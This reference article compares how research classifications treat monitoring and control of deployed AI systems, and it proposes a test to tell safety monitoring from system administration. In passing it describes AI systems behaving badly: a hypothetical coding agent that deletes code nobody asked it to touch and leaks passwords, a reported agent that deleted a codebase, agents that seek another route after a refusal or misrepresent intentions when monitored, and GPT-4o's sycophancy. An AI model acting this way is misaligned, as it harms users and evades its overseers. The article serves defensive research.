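# Monitoring and Control of Deployed AI Systems as a Category of Safety Research

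## Deployed AI systems, monitoring and control: the basic terms

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. Much of it concerns how to train and test a system, and whether to release it, before anyone relies on it. Another part, usually called monitoring and control, concerns systems already in use. Researchers develop ways to observe what these systems do and to intervene when they behave harmfully, for instance by blocking an action or shutting the system down.

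Such work is needed because testing has limits. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why a system that passed its tests still needs monitoring. Testers mostly work in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same system may also respond differently to the same input at different times. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently outside tests.

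### Models, systems and agents

An AI model is a computer program, usually built by learning from data, that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer or a photograph into a label. People almost always use a model as part of an AI system, which combines the model with the software, tools, permissions and safeguards around it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, makes much the same distinction and gives user interfaces and content filters as examples of what surrounds a model.

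Much of what a model can do depends on the system around it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a public chatbot cannot run code on its maker's servers, while a research system that the same company builds for itself might read proprietary code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. According to Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, language models also often comply more readily with harmful requests when they drive an agent than when they run as a chatbot. Monitoring therefore has to cover the finished system, because a safety test of the model alone does not establish how that system will behave.

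An agent is an AI system that works on a task over several steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line. It makes a plan, takes a step, reads the result and picks the next step, often without a person approving each one. An agent can therefore do damage directly, for example by deleting a file, whereas a chatbot's bad advice usually does damage only if a person follows it.

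In a hypothetical example, a software company runs a coding agent that completes 1,000,000 tasks a day. Engineers give it tasks such as fixing a bug or updating a program, and it has access to the internet and to the company's repositories (where programmers keep source code and its history). Each day 100 of the tasks, or one in 10,000, are harmful. For example, the agent deletes code that nobody asked it to touch, or sends a password to an outside address. The cause may be a malicious request, an instruction that someone hid on a web page for the agent to find, or an error by the model. Nobody at the company knows in advance which tasks will be harmful.

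The developer of an AI model or system is whoever builds it, and the deployer is whoever uses it in a particular setting. If the software company licenses a model from an AI laboratory and writes its own software around it, the laboratory is the developer of the model, and the company is both developer and deployer of the coding agent. European Union law calls the developer a "provider" and defines the term somewhat more broadly. Under the EU AI Act's definitions, as reproduced by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a firm can be a provider if it has someone else develop a system and then markets that system under its own name. The Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

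### When deployment begins

Deployment is the period in which a system does real work. Rao and colleagues date it from when a system enters "at least partial working operation", so deployment has begun if 20 engineers use the coding agent for actual repairs while the rest of the company waits. The agent's builders are still testing when they run it on copies of old faults to see how many it can fix.

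A system can be deployed under this definition without having any customers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses the term internal deployment for making an AI system available only to the organisation that develops it. Kwon and Casper distinguish this from development because the system already functions, performs tasks and generates value, even if only inside the company. For example, OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before its public release (Pistillo, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, 2025, revised 2026). Anthropic put several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 into provisional internal use while it was still training the model.

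One practical reason to count such use as deployment is that it can be riskier than public use. Companies often remove safeguards for their own staff; Kwon and Casper mention "helpful-only" versions, which developers design to comply with any request. Companies also give staff more access. An employee with the right permissions may be able to rewrite the system's standing instructions, and could turn it towards harmful ends on purpose or through a badly written prompt. Internal systems also lack the public users, outside researchers and journalists who report problems with public products, so the company's own monitoring may provide the only evidence that anything went wrong.

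It is still hard to say when deployment begins. Kwon and Casper argue that an internal system can slide from experiment into daily reliance with no single moment that clearly counts as deployment. The NIST definition only partly removes the difficulty, since somebody still has to decide when work is real. A sensible rule is to date deployment from the first task whose result someone depends on. Setting the date early also helps with drift, the change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system's capabilities may have changed substantially, though each change looked minor when the company made it.

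Legislators have defined deployment in different ways. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a company deploys a frontier model (roughly, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) only when it makes the model available to a third party. Separate clauses regulate in-house use. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use and send a state office summaries of their assessments, by default every three months. They must also review their safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", a phrase the law does not define, as Kwon and Casper observe.

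The EU's AI Act uses a different term, "putting into service", which *Article 3* defines to include supplying a system "for own use". Kwon and Casper think this suggests that the Act covers internal deployment. Pistillo considers the question open, partly because the Act exempts systems used only for scientific research and development. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could be read more broadly than public or commercial release.

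The broad reading of "deployed", which includes a company's internal use, is better for classifying research, however courts interpret the statutes. A legislature may have reasons to make a legal duty begin at a sale, but a research classification groups methods, and these change little between internal and external use. For example, a filter that stops the coding agent from leaking a password does the same job whether the agent serves paying customers or the company's own engineers.

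### Measuring and acting

Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any type of measurement, potentially continuous, including tracking, evaluation and data gathering. They limit it to the system and the components that interact with it directly, which excludes, for example, statistics on how many firms have adopted AI. Control means keeping a running system's behaviour within set limits, usually by acting on what monitoring shows. An intervention is an act that changes what the system does or is allowed to do, such as blocking a command, pausing a task, withdrawing a permission or shutting the whole system down.

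Casper, Mindermann and colleagues define control to include monitoring, which makes sense in engineering because engineers can hardly regulate what they do not observe. The two are still worth distinguishing, because one can work while the other is missing. Rao and colleagues report that a participant at a NIST workshop complained that it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly. The participant's organisation may have had excellent monitoring without any means of control.

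When a system has both monitoring and control, they form a feedback loop. For a coding agent, the loop starts with a statement of desired behaviour: the agent may edit only the repository named in its task and may not send passwords outside the company. Monitoring software then observes the agent by recording each command it issues, including one that would upload a file to an unfamiliar address. The software compares this command with the stated limits, finds a password in the file, and intervenes by blocking the upload and suspending the task.

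Then it observes again, because after a refusal the agent may try a second address or break the file into pieces. The upload may also turn out to have been a legitimate backup, in which case the rule was too strict. The new observation is used in the next comparison, and over time such observations give the staff grounds to tighten the agent's permissions or relax the rule.

Loops differ greatly in speed. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues give the example of a company that runs its chatbot's replies through a detector of unsafe text before users see them, so the whole loop finishes before a reply is delivered. If the software company instead had someone read the coding agent's records every Friday, that person could repair damage and prevent a repetition, but would be too late to protect Monday's password. Slow review depends on an audit trail, a protected record from which investigators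 can reconstruct what a system did. Investigators will also want an audit trail after an incident, an event in which a deployed system caused harm or came close to it.

"AI control" is also the name of a research programme on keeping AI systems within limits even if they try to resist or undermine oversight.

### What a monitor reads, and two ways it can err

Some comparisons need only a fixed rule, such as a list of permitted addresses. Others require judgement and are usually made with a classifier, a model that assigns an input to a class (in this field, mostly "harmful" or "harmless"). Many classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the monitor flags a case.

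The classifier's input may be the user's request, the system's answer, or a command that an agent is about to run. It may also be the chain of thought, which is the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. Or it may be the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally between input and output. A small classifier that takes activations as input is called a probe.

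Every monitor misses some harmful cases and flags some harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. If it flags 90 of the coding agent's 100 harmful tasks, its recall is 90% and it misses ten. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. At a rate of 1%, the monitor would flag 9,999 of the day's 999,900 harmless tasks.

Neither figure means much without the other. A monitor that flags every task has perfect recall and is useless, and one that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero. Lowering the threshold will generally raise both, so a claim about recall ought to come with the false positive rate at the same threshold. (Precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, depends in addition on how rare harm is.)

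### What a classification has to do

Funders use a classification of safety research to see which areas are underfunded. Survey writers use it to decide which work to compare, and standards bodies use it to decide what a document on a given subject must cover. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues say the purposes of their list of research areas include research funding, standards and international coordination.

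A category needs a rule of inclusion clear enough that two people who read the same project description would classify it the same way. Such a rule is hard to write for monitoring and control because the field is so close to system administration, the work of keeping computer systems available, correctly configured, fast enough and secure. An alert that a coding agent has become slow and an alert that it has leaked a password may come from the same log file and go to the same engineer. A rule that included all "work on watching deployed AI systems" would cover both, along with much of the ordinary work of running a data centre.

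Overlap between categories can lead to double counting. If the same password filter counts as both security research and monitoring, a funder who adds up the categories will overestimate how much research exists. Some overlap is probably unavoidable. Rao and colleagues designed their six categories of monitoring to be "largely mutually exclusive" but concede that ambiguity remains. Large gaps are worse, because work that fits no category can easily go unfunded. For example, a category limited to publicly released products would exclude research on a coding agent that only its developer's staff can use, even if that agent can change many repositories.

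## How published classifications draw the category

Four classifications published between 2021 and 2026 all cover the work of watching AI systems. Each draws the boundary differently, mainly because they sort the work by different criteria: what it does about a hazard, when in a system's life it applies, or what it measures. The Control category in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* comes closest to monitoring and control as defined above, although it leaves out the monitoring of users.

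### Sorting by what the work does about a hazard

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides machine-learning safety into four problems. Robustness research helps systems withstand hazards such as rare events and deliberate attacks. Monitoring research identifies hazards, alignment research steers systems towards suitable objectives, and systemic safety research makes a system's surroundings less dangerous. The four authors, from UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, focused on problems they expected to get worse as models became more capable. They call the list non-exhaustive and do not describe a formal survey behind it.

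Under monitoring they list five research problems:

- Anomaly detection is the spotting of inputs or events unlike those that a system normally meets.
- Calibration makes a model's stated confidence match its record. If a calibrated model predicts a 70% chance of rain on many days, it rains on 70% of them.
- Work on honest and truthful outputs tries to get models to assert only what they believe.
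- Backdoor research looks for hidden flaws that an attacker has planted, for example in a face-recognition system that admits anyone who wears a particular piece of jewellery.
- Research on emergent hazardous capabilities looks for dangerous abilities that a model's designers did not expect.

Anomaly detection has the clearest connection with deployment. Hendrycks and colleagues want detectors to warn the people who operate AI systems, as alarms do in nuclear power stations and air traffic control. They ask for high recall with few false alarms, because operators who hear too many alarms stop responding to them. A detector could also catch malicious use, since people who misuse a system have reason to try new methods. It could then trigger a fail-safe and alert a person. Detectors were weak at the time, and those for large-scale images could not reliably recognise random noise as anomalous.

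Calibration and honesty also matter in deployment, because whoever supervises a running system needs to know when to override it, but most of the proposed work on them takes place earlier, in training and testing. The other two problems, backdoors and unexpected capabilities, do not depend on deployment. Attackers plant backdoors during training, and the suggested remedies include finding the poisoned training data and removing the backdoor from the model. For unexpected capabilities, the suggestions include methods for removing capabilities a model has learned and a constantly updated set of screening tests.

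A funder who took "monitoring", as Hendrycks and colleagues use the term, to mean the monitoring of deployed systems would count a good deal of work on training and pre-release testing. "Systemic safety" could cause the opposite mistake. They describe it as reducing "deployment hazards", but the two directions they develop are machine learning for cybersecurity and machine learning for better institutional decisions. Intrusion detection appears under both headings, as a use for anomaly detectors under monitoring and as a cybersecurity tool under systemic safety.

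Sorting by function has the advantage of keeping different uses of the same method together. For example, researchers can use the same probe to look for deception in a laboratory test and in live traffic. A scheme based on timing has to list the probe under both stages or leave out one of its uses.

### Sorting by stage of a system's life

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) sorts research by when it applies. The classification came out of an April 2025 conference in Singapore attended by more than 100 people from 11 countries. A planning committee of eight drafted it from the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review backed by 33 governments, and from more than a dozen research agendas, including the 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. The participants then commented on the draft over several rounds.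 The classification is thus a negotiated synthesis, and Tegmark and colleagues do not claim that their definitions are better than others.

One published classification adopts a model of defence in depth, in which several layers of protection back one another up. Its three areas are Risk Assessment, which measures how likely and how severe a harm is; Development, which covers specifying, building and verifying a system; and Control, which covers monitoring and intervening after deployment. This places much of the 2021 monitoring list outside Control. The search for dangerous capabilities, for example, becomes part of Risk Assessment.

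One 2025 classification divides control into AI system monitoring, AI ecosystem monitoring and societal resilience research. Ecosystem monitoring extends the work from a single system to its wider environment. Resilience research aims to strengthen economic and security infrastructure so that society can adapt to changes that AI brings. The classification defines control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed so that it behaves as desired. Resilience research falls outside this definition, because a study of how an economy absorbs AI-related change neither observes a particular system nor acts on one.

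A second difficulty is where a system ends. Tegmark and colleagues draw their three areas as overlapping circles and explain that Development and Control overlap because people disagree about what counts as part of the system. Their example is an external filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. If the language model alone is the system, the filter acts on it from outside and belongs to Control. If the filter is part of the system, building it belongs to Development. (Each area number in the printed caption appears to be one too low, so that the filter lands in Development and Risk Assessment instead.)

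The July 2026 edition, which followed a second meeting in Singapore in May, kept the definition of control word for word but changed what the category contains. Ecosystem monitoring moved to a new fourth pillar, Societal Resilience. Two parts remained under control. The first is conventional monitoring and intervention, which includes checks on a system's inputs, outputs, chain of thought and internal activity. The second concerns highly capable systems that may try to undermine oversight.

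Casper, Mindermann and colleagues give growing misuse and malfunction as the reason for the new pillar. They write that these incidents show that "harm prevention efforts alone are insufficient", and they wanted to emphasise preparing society for failures. This explains why resilience deserves more prominence, but not why ecosystem monitoring should leave Control. They partly answer that question by calling ecosystem monitoring a foundation of resilience, because tracking AI systems, data and impacts supports accountability and public understanding.

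This answer holds for most of the work classified as ecosystem monitoring, such as methods for tracing where a model or an AI-generated image came from and records of who uses large amounts of computing power. This information is useful to governments and researchers who don't run the systems themselves.

It works less well for user monitoring, which Casper, Mindermann and colleagues also place there. They describe it as a way for AI service providers to identify people who misuse a system or whom the system may harm psychologically. The provider watches how people use its own system and can intervene, which is the feedback loop they describe under Control. Their example is Anthropic, which reported in late 2025 that it had identified and responded to people who used its Claude model to automate cyberattacks. They cite this case again under incident response.

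Other work also falls on both sides of the new boundary. Hardware that can attest who is running which AI system appears under both Control and ecosystem monitoring. In the summary for policymakers, ecosystem monitoring includes detecting and shutting down misuse campaigns by groups of agents, and shutting down a campaign is an intervention.

Even so, moving resilience out was an improvement, because the contents of Control now match its definition much better. But the change makes comparison over time harder. Suppose a government spent $10 million on Control under the 2025 scheme, including $4 million on ecosystem monitoring and resilience. If it continued the same projects under the 2026 scheme, its recorded spending on Control would fall to $6 million.

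Both editions exclude policy research and focus on general-purpose AI. The 2026 edition explicitly excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars, although Hendrycks and colleagues had used autonomous vehicles as a leading example. Monitoring a self-driving car on the road would meet the definition of control but fall outside the document's scope.

### Sorting by what is measured

The NIST report by Rao and colleagues is narrower than the other three schemes because it classifies only the monitoring of deployed systems. It is also the only one of the four with a documented procedure for deriving categories from data.

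Staff started in April 2025 with five papers that in-house specialists had suggested, and expanded the set to 23 by following citations and searching online. They drafted a list of categories from these papers. Separately, they gave the abstracts to three language models and asked for a classification, with the hint that about six categories should be enough. They then combined and revised the results.

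Three online workshops followed in April and May. One had 33 specialists from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 participants, including academics, deployers, independent evaluators and providers of computing power. Rao and colleagues put the number of outside experts at about 200. The three attendance figures add up to 216, but the total given in the account of the method is more than 250. Participants in the largest workshop devised their own categories before seeing the draft, then said what was missing or redundant. Two reviewers sorted all the workshop statements into categories, and the team did the same with excerpts from the literature, which by then had grown to 87 papers.

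The procedure produced six categories. The codebook gives a guiding question, a definition and one or two sample quotations for each.

| Category | What it measures | Example from the codebook, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | How to detect that a model has become stale |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure provides consistent service | How much downtime occurs during particular tasks |
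| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including quality and transparency | How well people and AI perform together over time |
| Security | Where the system is vulnerable to attack and misuse | Whether a model is trying to subvert monitoring |
| Compliance | Whether the system adheres to laws, standards and guidelines | Whether use stays within acceptable-use policies |
| Large-scale impacts | System properties with wide downstream effects | Which external effects of use are observable at the system |

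The consultation is some evidence that the list covers what practitioners care about. The choice of six categories is less well supported because it matches the number hinted at in the prompt, although human reviewers also drafted categories and revised them after the workshops.

A bigger weakness is the codebook's lack of rules for borderline cases. Suppose a user asks the coding agent to write malicious software. Detecting that request is security monitoring because the request is misuse, and compliance monitoring because it breaks the terms of service. If the monitor has to work out what the user intended, human-factors monitoring is involved too, since Rao and colleagues list limited understanding of user intent as a gap in that category. They don't report how often their two reviewers agreed, so readers can't tell how much such cases mattered.

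Each definition in the codebook begins with "measuring", so the scheme has no category for intervention. Workshop participants evidently thought intervention important, since they asked who could act on a finding and who was responsible for remedying an incident. The report lists both as open questions. The omission is reasonable in a report on monitoring, but a funder could not use the six categories to classify research on, say, how to suspend an agent safely.

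The wider ecosystem is mostly out of scope too, but Rao and colleagues include large-scale impacts if the property measured belongs to the system itself. That limit is hard to keep for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because following them after release means looking far beyond any one system. Rao and colleagues discuss these models under large-scale impacts, and workshop participants pointed out that they are difficult to monitor and impossible to withdraw. The 2026 Singapore edition puts tracing them under ecosystem monitoring.

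The report includes an operational category because it starts from everything people measure in a running system, including downtime. A classification that starts from hazards would probably leave downtime out. Software companies monitored their products long before modern AI, and Rao and colleagues trace current practice to methods that were taking shape by 2008. Even so, operational monitoring received less attention than most categories, both at the workshops and in the literature.

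MIT's AI risk mitigation taxonomy instead separates technical from operational controls. The software that stops the coding agent from sending a password would be a technical control, and the daily review of what it blocks would be an operational one. This division suits a company that has to assign work to departments, but it is less suitable for classifying research because it can separate two halves of the same feedback loop.

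### Where six items fall

The table compares how the four schemes classify six items. An output filter checks a system's answers before anyone receives them, and an uptime dashboard shows whether the system is available. User monitoring looks for harmful patterns in how people use a system. An off-switch stops the system, a sandbox restricts what it can reach, and an incident report describes something that went wrong. "Inferred" marks a placement that follows from a scheme's definitions or scope, and "none" means the scheme has no natural place for the item.

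| Item | Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) | Tegmark and colleagues (2025) | Rao and colleagues (2026) | Singapore Consensus (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Monitoring (inferred) | Control or Development | Security, for detection only (inferred) | Control |
| Uptime dashboard | None | None | Operational | None |
| User monitoring | Monitoring | Control (inferred) | Security, Compliance or Human factors (inferred) | Societal Resilience |
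| Off-switch | None, though Monitoring covers what triggers it | Control (inferred) | None | Control (inferred) |
| Sandbox | None | Development or Control (inferred) | None | Development |
| Incident report | None | Control (inferred) | A method used across categories | Societal Resilience |

The classifications come closest to agreeing on output filters, but they still differ on where the boundary of the system lies. The 2026 Singapore edition puts these filters under Control but also counts them as components of an AI system, which would place them under Development by the reasoning of the 2025 diagram. The NIST scheme covers recognising a dangerous answer, which is a measurement, but not blocking it, which is an intervention.

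Only the NIST scheme includes the uptime dashboard, because it covers any measurement of a deployed system. Hendrycks and colleagues define safety research with an emphasis on long-term and rare but severe risks, which excludes routine availability. The Singapore documents exclude the dashboard less clearly. They limit their scope to research that makes AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful, but their definition of control, read literally, covers an engineer who notices that the coding agent has stopped and restarts it. That definition therefore needs a separate test to distinguish safety monitoring from system administration.

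The classifications place user monitoring in different categories because they differ on what the monitor observes. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as observing hazards, and they include malicious use among the hazards an anomaly detector should find. The 2025 Singapore edition put user monitoring under Control, which covered both the system and the ecosystem, so the placement did not depend on which of the two was being monitored. The 2026 edition separates them and places user monitoring with the ecosystem. This makes some sense if an attacker spreads a campaign over several accounts or several companies' models, because no single system's records will show all of it. Control is the better category when a company searches its own coding agent's records for signs of misuse.

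Classifications disagree about whether intervention, such as using an off-switch, belongs in the category. Both Singapore editions include it, and the 2026 policymakers' summary lists under Control the ability to intervene while an agent is running. A companion report in the same volume, on managing the risks of agents, puts interruptibility under "Operation and Monitoring". Hendrycks and colleagues mention stopping an agent only as something a detector might prompt. They cite *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, in their chapter on alignment, in connection with agents that are uncertain about their true objective and with unintended goals such as self-preservation. Building a switch that works is a separate research subject from training an agent not to resist it, and only the first is control under the Singapore definition.

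A software company builds a sandbox before its coding agent starts work, but the sandbox restricts the agent during every task, so it could be classified by either time. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues classify it by when it is designed. They list sandboxing among ways to avoid hazardous capabilities, as a limit on an agent's autonomy, and mention a July 2025 case in which an agent deleted a software company's entire codebase.

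An argument for their choice is that a fixed sandbox involves no feedback, since it imposes the same limits whatever the agent does. The argument weakens if operators adjust the limits in response to what they observe. The sandbox then becomes a means of intervention, and a classification by stage would have to put its construction under Development and its adjustment under Control. The NIST scheme omits both because neither is a measurement.

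The schemes classify incident reporting differently because reports come after the harm and often serve people outside the company. Rao and colleagues treat incident monitoring as a method that any of their categories may use, not as a separate category. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues put reporting under Societal Resilience and compare it with the way competing aircraft manufacturers pool accident data, because one company's report can help others prevent the same failure. They also note under Control that monitoring helps people write such reports, and the policymakers' summary assigns some internal reporting procedures to Risk Assessment. A single incident at the software company could therefore involve three of the four pillars, as its monitors record what the agent did, its staff escalate the problem, and an outside body collects the report.

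## Telling safety monitoring from system administration

System administrators work in the same feedback loop as safety monitors, for example when they restart a coding agent that has stopped. The two fields therefore have to be distinguished by what people measure and which harms they want to prevent.

### What administrators do

According to a task list from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, system administrators install, repair and update hardware and software, which includes patching (installing small fixes, often for security flaws). They manage accounts and access rights, maintain configurations, make backups and restore systems after a failure. They also look after performance, capacity and availability (the share of time a system is usable). At the software company, an administrator might renew the coding agent's access to a repository, patch the servers the agent runs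 on and recover deleted code from a backup.

The list includes basic security, so administrators, like safety researchers, protect people from harm as well as keeping machines running.

System administration has changed as services have grown. According to Google's *Introduction* to site reliability engineering, the company's approach to running large services, the traditional split between developers and operators led to conflict. Developers wanted to release new features, operators wanted nothing to break, and most outages follow a change. DevOps brought development and operations together and automated much of software testing and release. Google took a related approach, hiring software engineers to run its services and write programs that replace manual work. It caps their operational duties, such as answering alerts, at half their time.

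Two of Google's practices are relevant to AI systems. First, Google strictly sorts monitoring output by how soon a person must act. An alert requires action at once, a ticket requires action within days, and everything else goes into a log that nobody is expected to read unless something else prompts them. Second, because Google attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system, its engineers release updates gradually, look for problems, and roll back to the earlier version if they find any.

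Operators of machine learning systems have to watch for a new problem, which is that a model can get worse without any change to its code when the data it receives no longer resemble the data it learned from. Machine learning operations, or MLOps, therefore extends DevOps to data and models. *On Continuous Integration / Continuous Delivery for Automated Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2022) contrasts this with traditional software, for which monitoring mostly means measuring latency, the time a system takes to respond. *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (2024) explains that MLOps teams also retrain models continuously as part of the release process.

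*Update Opacity* (2026) describes how drift detection fits into this work. Software compares recent inputs with reference data, often the data used to train the current model. If the two have drifted apart, staff investigate, retrain the model or roll it back.

Drift detection is closer to safety monitoring than an uptime check is, but it responds to change, so it can miss harm that is constant. If one coding task in 10,000 has been harmful since the agent's first day, comparing today's tasks with last month's gives no warning. Rao and colleagues say that DevOps and MLOps tools cover only a small part of the measurement that more advanced AI systems require. They give no figure to support this, but the coding agent's metrics illustrate the gap. Rao and colleagues also mention that firms have proposed successors for generative AI under names such as LLMOps and AgentOps.

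### What a service level objective leaves out

Reliability engineers decide whether a service is good enough by setting service level objectives. Google's *Service Level Objectives* starts from an indicator, a measurement of some aspect of the service, such as the share of requests that succeed. The objective is a target for that indicator. (A service level agreement is a contract that adds consequences, such as a rebate, if the service misses the target.)

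The target is deliberately below 100% because users can't tell 99.999% availability from perfection and each further improvement costs more. The difference between the target and 100% is the error budget, the amount of failure the team can accept. In an example from Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a service with a 99.9% objective receives 3 million requests in four weeks, so its budget is 3,000 errors. One outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half of it. The team can take risks with new releases while some of the budget remains, but may have to pause releases once it runs out.

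Suppose the software company sets a 99.9% success target for its coding agent, which runs 1,000,000 tasks a day. The target allows 1,000 failures a day. If 400 tasks crash or time out one day, the success rate is 99.96%, and the dashboard shows a healthy service with failures 600 below the limit.

The dashboard counts the day's 100 harmful tasks as successes, so they are not among the 400. In each one, the agent started, ran its commands and returned a result. When the agent sent a password to an outside address, the upload worked. Google's example has the same limitation because its engineers count a web request as failed only if the server returns an error code beginning with 5.

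Counting the harmful tasks as failures would barely help, because the day would then have 500 failures and a success rate of 99.95%, still comfortably within the objective. An error budget counts all failures equally, even though an engineer can rerun a task that timed out but cannot take back a disclosed password. The company could set a separate and much stricter objective for harmful tasks, but it would then have to identify those tasks, which an ordinary dashboard cannot do. A filter that blocked them might even lower the success rate on the dashboard, if the company recorded each blocked task as a failure.

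Reliability engineers also pay attention to content. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends monitoring four main signals: latency, traffic, errors and saturation (how close a service is to its capacity). Errors include responses that carry a success code but the wrong content, which Google warns only tests of the whole system can detect. Google also recommends tracking every system's correctness, but says that meeting a correctness target is "usually not an SRE responsibility", because correctness often depends on the data rather than the infrastructure.

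Google suggests two ways to measure correctness. Engineers can feed the system inputs whose correct outputs they already know. For the coding agent, the company could run 50 old repair jobs every hour and check the results against the known fixes. That would reveal a decline in the agent's skill, but not how it responded this morning to a web page containing a hidden instruction. Engineers can also sample real cases and work out the correct results by an independent method. Google cautions that this assumes such a method is possible and practical. It probably is for Google's example, a league table in a mobile game, but finding one for an open-ended coding task is a research problem.

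### A four-question test

The following test is this reference's own proposal for separating safety monitoring from system administration:

1. Is the harm a failure of service or a result of the system's behaviour?
2. Is the measured variable the state of the infrastructure or the meaning of an output or act?
3. Can correct behaviour be specified in advance?
4. Can the monitored system change its behaviour in response to monitoring?

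A service fails when it is unavailable, too slow or unable to finish its work. If the coding agent crashes halfway through a repair, the service has failed. If it completes the repair but also deletes a folder that nobody mentioned, the harm comes from its behaviour. The distinction depends on the cause of the harm, not its severity. An outage of an AI system that sorts emergency calls could lead to deaths, but preventing it would still be administration. Some events involve both fields. When an agent starts deleting a live database, stopping the deletion is control, and restoring the data from a backup is administration.

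One way to check what a monitor measures is to imagine replacing the 100 harmful tasks with harmless ones that take equally long, use the same computing power and return the same status codes. If the monitor's readings would stay the same, it measures infrastructure. The success dashboard would not change. The output of a classifier that reads the agent's commands should change, because it depends on what each command does and whether the task called for it.

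Correct behaviour is easy to specify for a target such as "respond within 100 milliseconds", because response time can be measured directly. Some limits on an agent are just as exact, such as a list of the addresses it may contact. But a rule that the agent should delete only code that the task makes unnecessary must be interpreted anew for each task. Rao and colleagues report that operators often lack ground truth, meaning verified correct answers to compare with a system's output. Such answers may arrive late, be expensive or not exist.

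An AI system may adapt to monitoring and control, whereas a server does not run faster because someone has attached a latency alarm to it. An agent whose action is refused may look for another way to get the same result. A model can also change through training if its developers use a monitor's verdicts to reward or penalise it. Rao and colleagues cite warnings that a system aware of being monitored might misrepresent its intentions, though they do not estimate how common this is. System administrators also deal with adaptation, but it comes from intruders, who change their methods when a firewall stops them, rather than from the server.

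The classification should depend on the question about harm. The other three questions show how far ordinary tools can do the job. A list of permitted addresses that keeps the agent from sending data elsewhere belongs to monitoring and control, even though an administrator could install it in an afternoon and it needs little new research. A monitor that must recognise an unrequested deletion needs much more research, because it has to judge meaning without an exact rule and the agent may find another way to do the same damage.

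### Applying the test to six tools

| Tool | Source of the harm | What it measures | Correct behaviour specifiable in advance? | Can the system adapt? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency alarm | Failure of service | Response time | Yes | No | Administration |
| Credential check | Either | Identity and permissions | Yes | An agent may find another credential | By purpose |
| Sandbox | Either | Nothing by itself | Yes, for fixed limits | An agent may find a way out | By purpose |
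| Log | Either | Timings and errors, or the content of acts | Depends on what it records | Yes, if the system can learn of the log or alter it | By purpose |
| Rollback | Either | Nothing by itself | Depends on what prompted it | Depends on what prompted it | By purpose |
| Output classifier | Usually behaviour | Meaning | Only in part | Yes | Usually safety monitoring |

A credential check confirms who is asking for access and what they may do. Using it to keep former employees out of a company's payroll system is system administration. The company could also use the same software to limit a coding agent's behaviour, by giving it access only to the repository named in its task. Sandboxes have the same two uses. Engineers may isolate a program so that it cannot use up the memory that other programs need, or isolate an agent so that it cannot reach live customer data.

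Logs are the most widely shared of these tools, and their default settings favour administration. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises the records software produces about its own operation. Its *AI Agent Observability* explains that engineers normally use these records to monitor and troubleshoot an application. With agents, whose behaviour varies from run to run, the records also feed tools that evaluate quality. The project's technical conventions include fields for an evaluator's score and a label such as "pass" or "fail".

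OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the number of tokens (roughly, pieces of words) in a response, but makes recording the text of the messages optional. The text may contain private information, which is a good reason for caution. But a company that keeps only the counts would know that a task produced 180 tokens without knowing that they included a password. Google's practice of leaving logs unread until something prompts a search adds to the problem, because a harmful task that finishes normally doesn't prompt a search.

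Even the clearest cases in the table have exceptions. A latency alarm might go off because the agent had started a large unauthorised computing job, although ordinary heavy use could trigger the same alarm. A company might use an output classifier only to check that replies are in the customer's language, which is quality control.

A weakness of classifying tools by purpose is that people can claim whatever purpose attracts money. A firm might present its uptime dashboard as a safety monitor. A reviewer can guard against this by asking the firm to name a harmful behaviour and explain how the tool would detect or prevent it. If the tool measures something, the reviewer can test it by replacing harmful tasks with harmless ones that run equally fast. The dashboard would fail this test because its readings would stay the same. For a sandbox or a credential check, the firm should be able to name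 the act it blocks.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI used a rollback, a standard administrative tool, to deal with a fault that standard administrative metrics could not reveal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that was rolled out on 24 and 25 April. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to please the user. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users widely reported that ChatGPT had supported delusions and destructive ideas.

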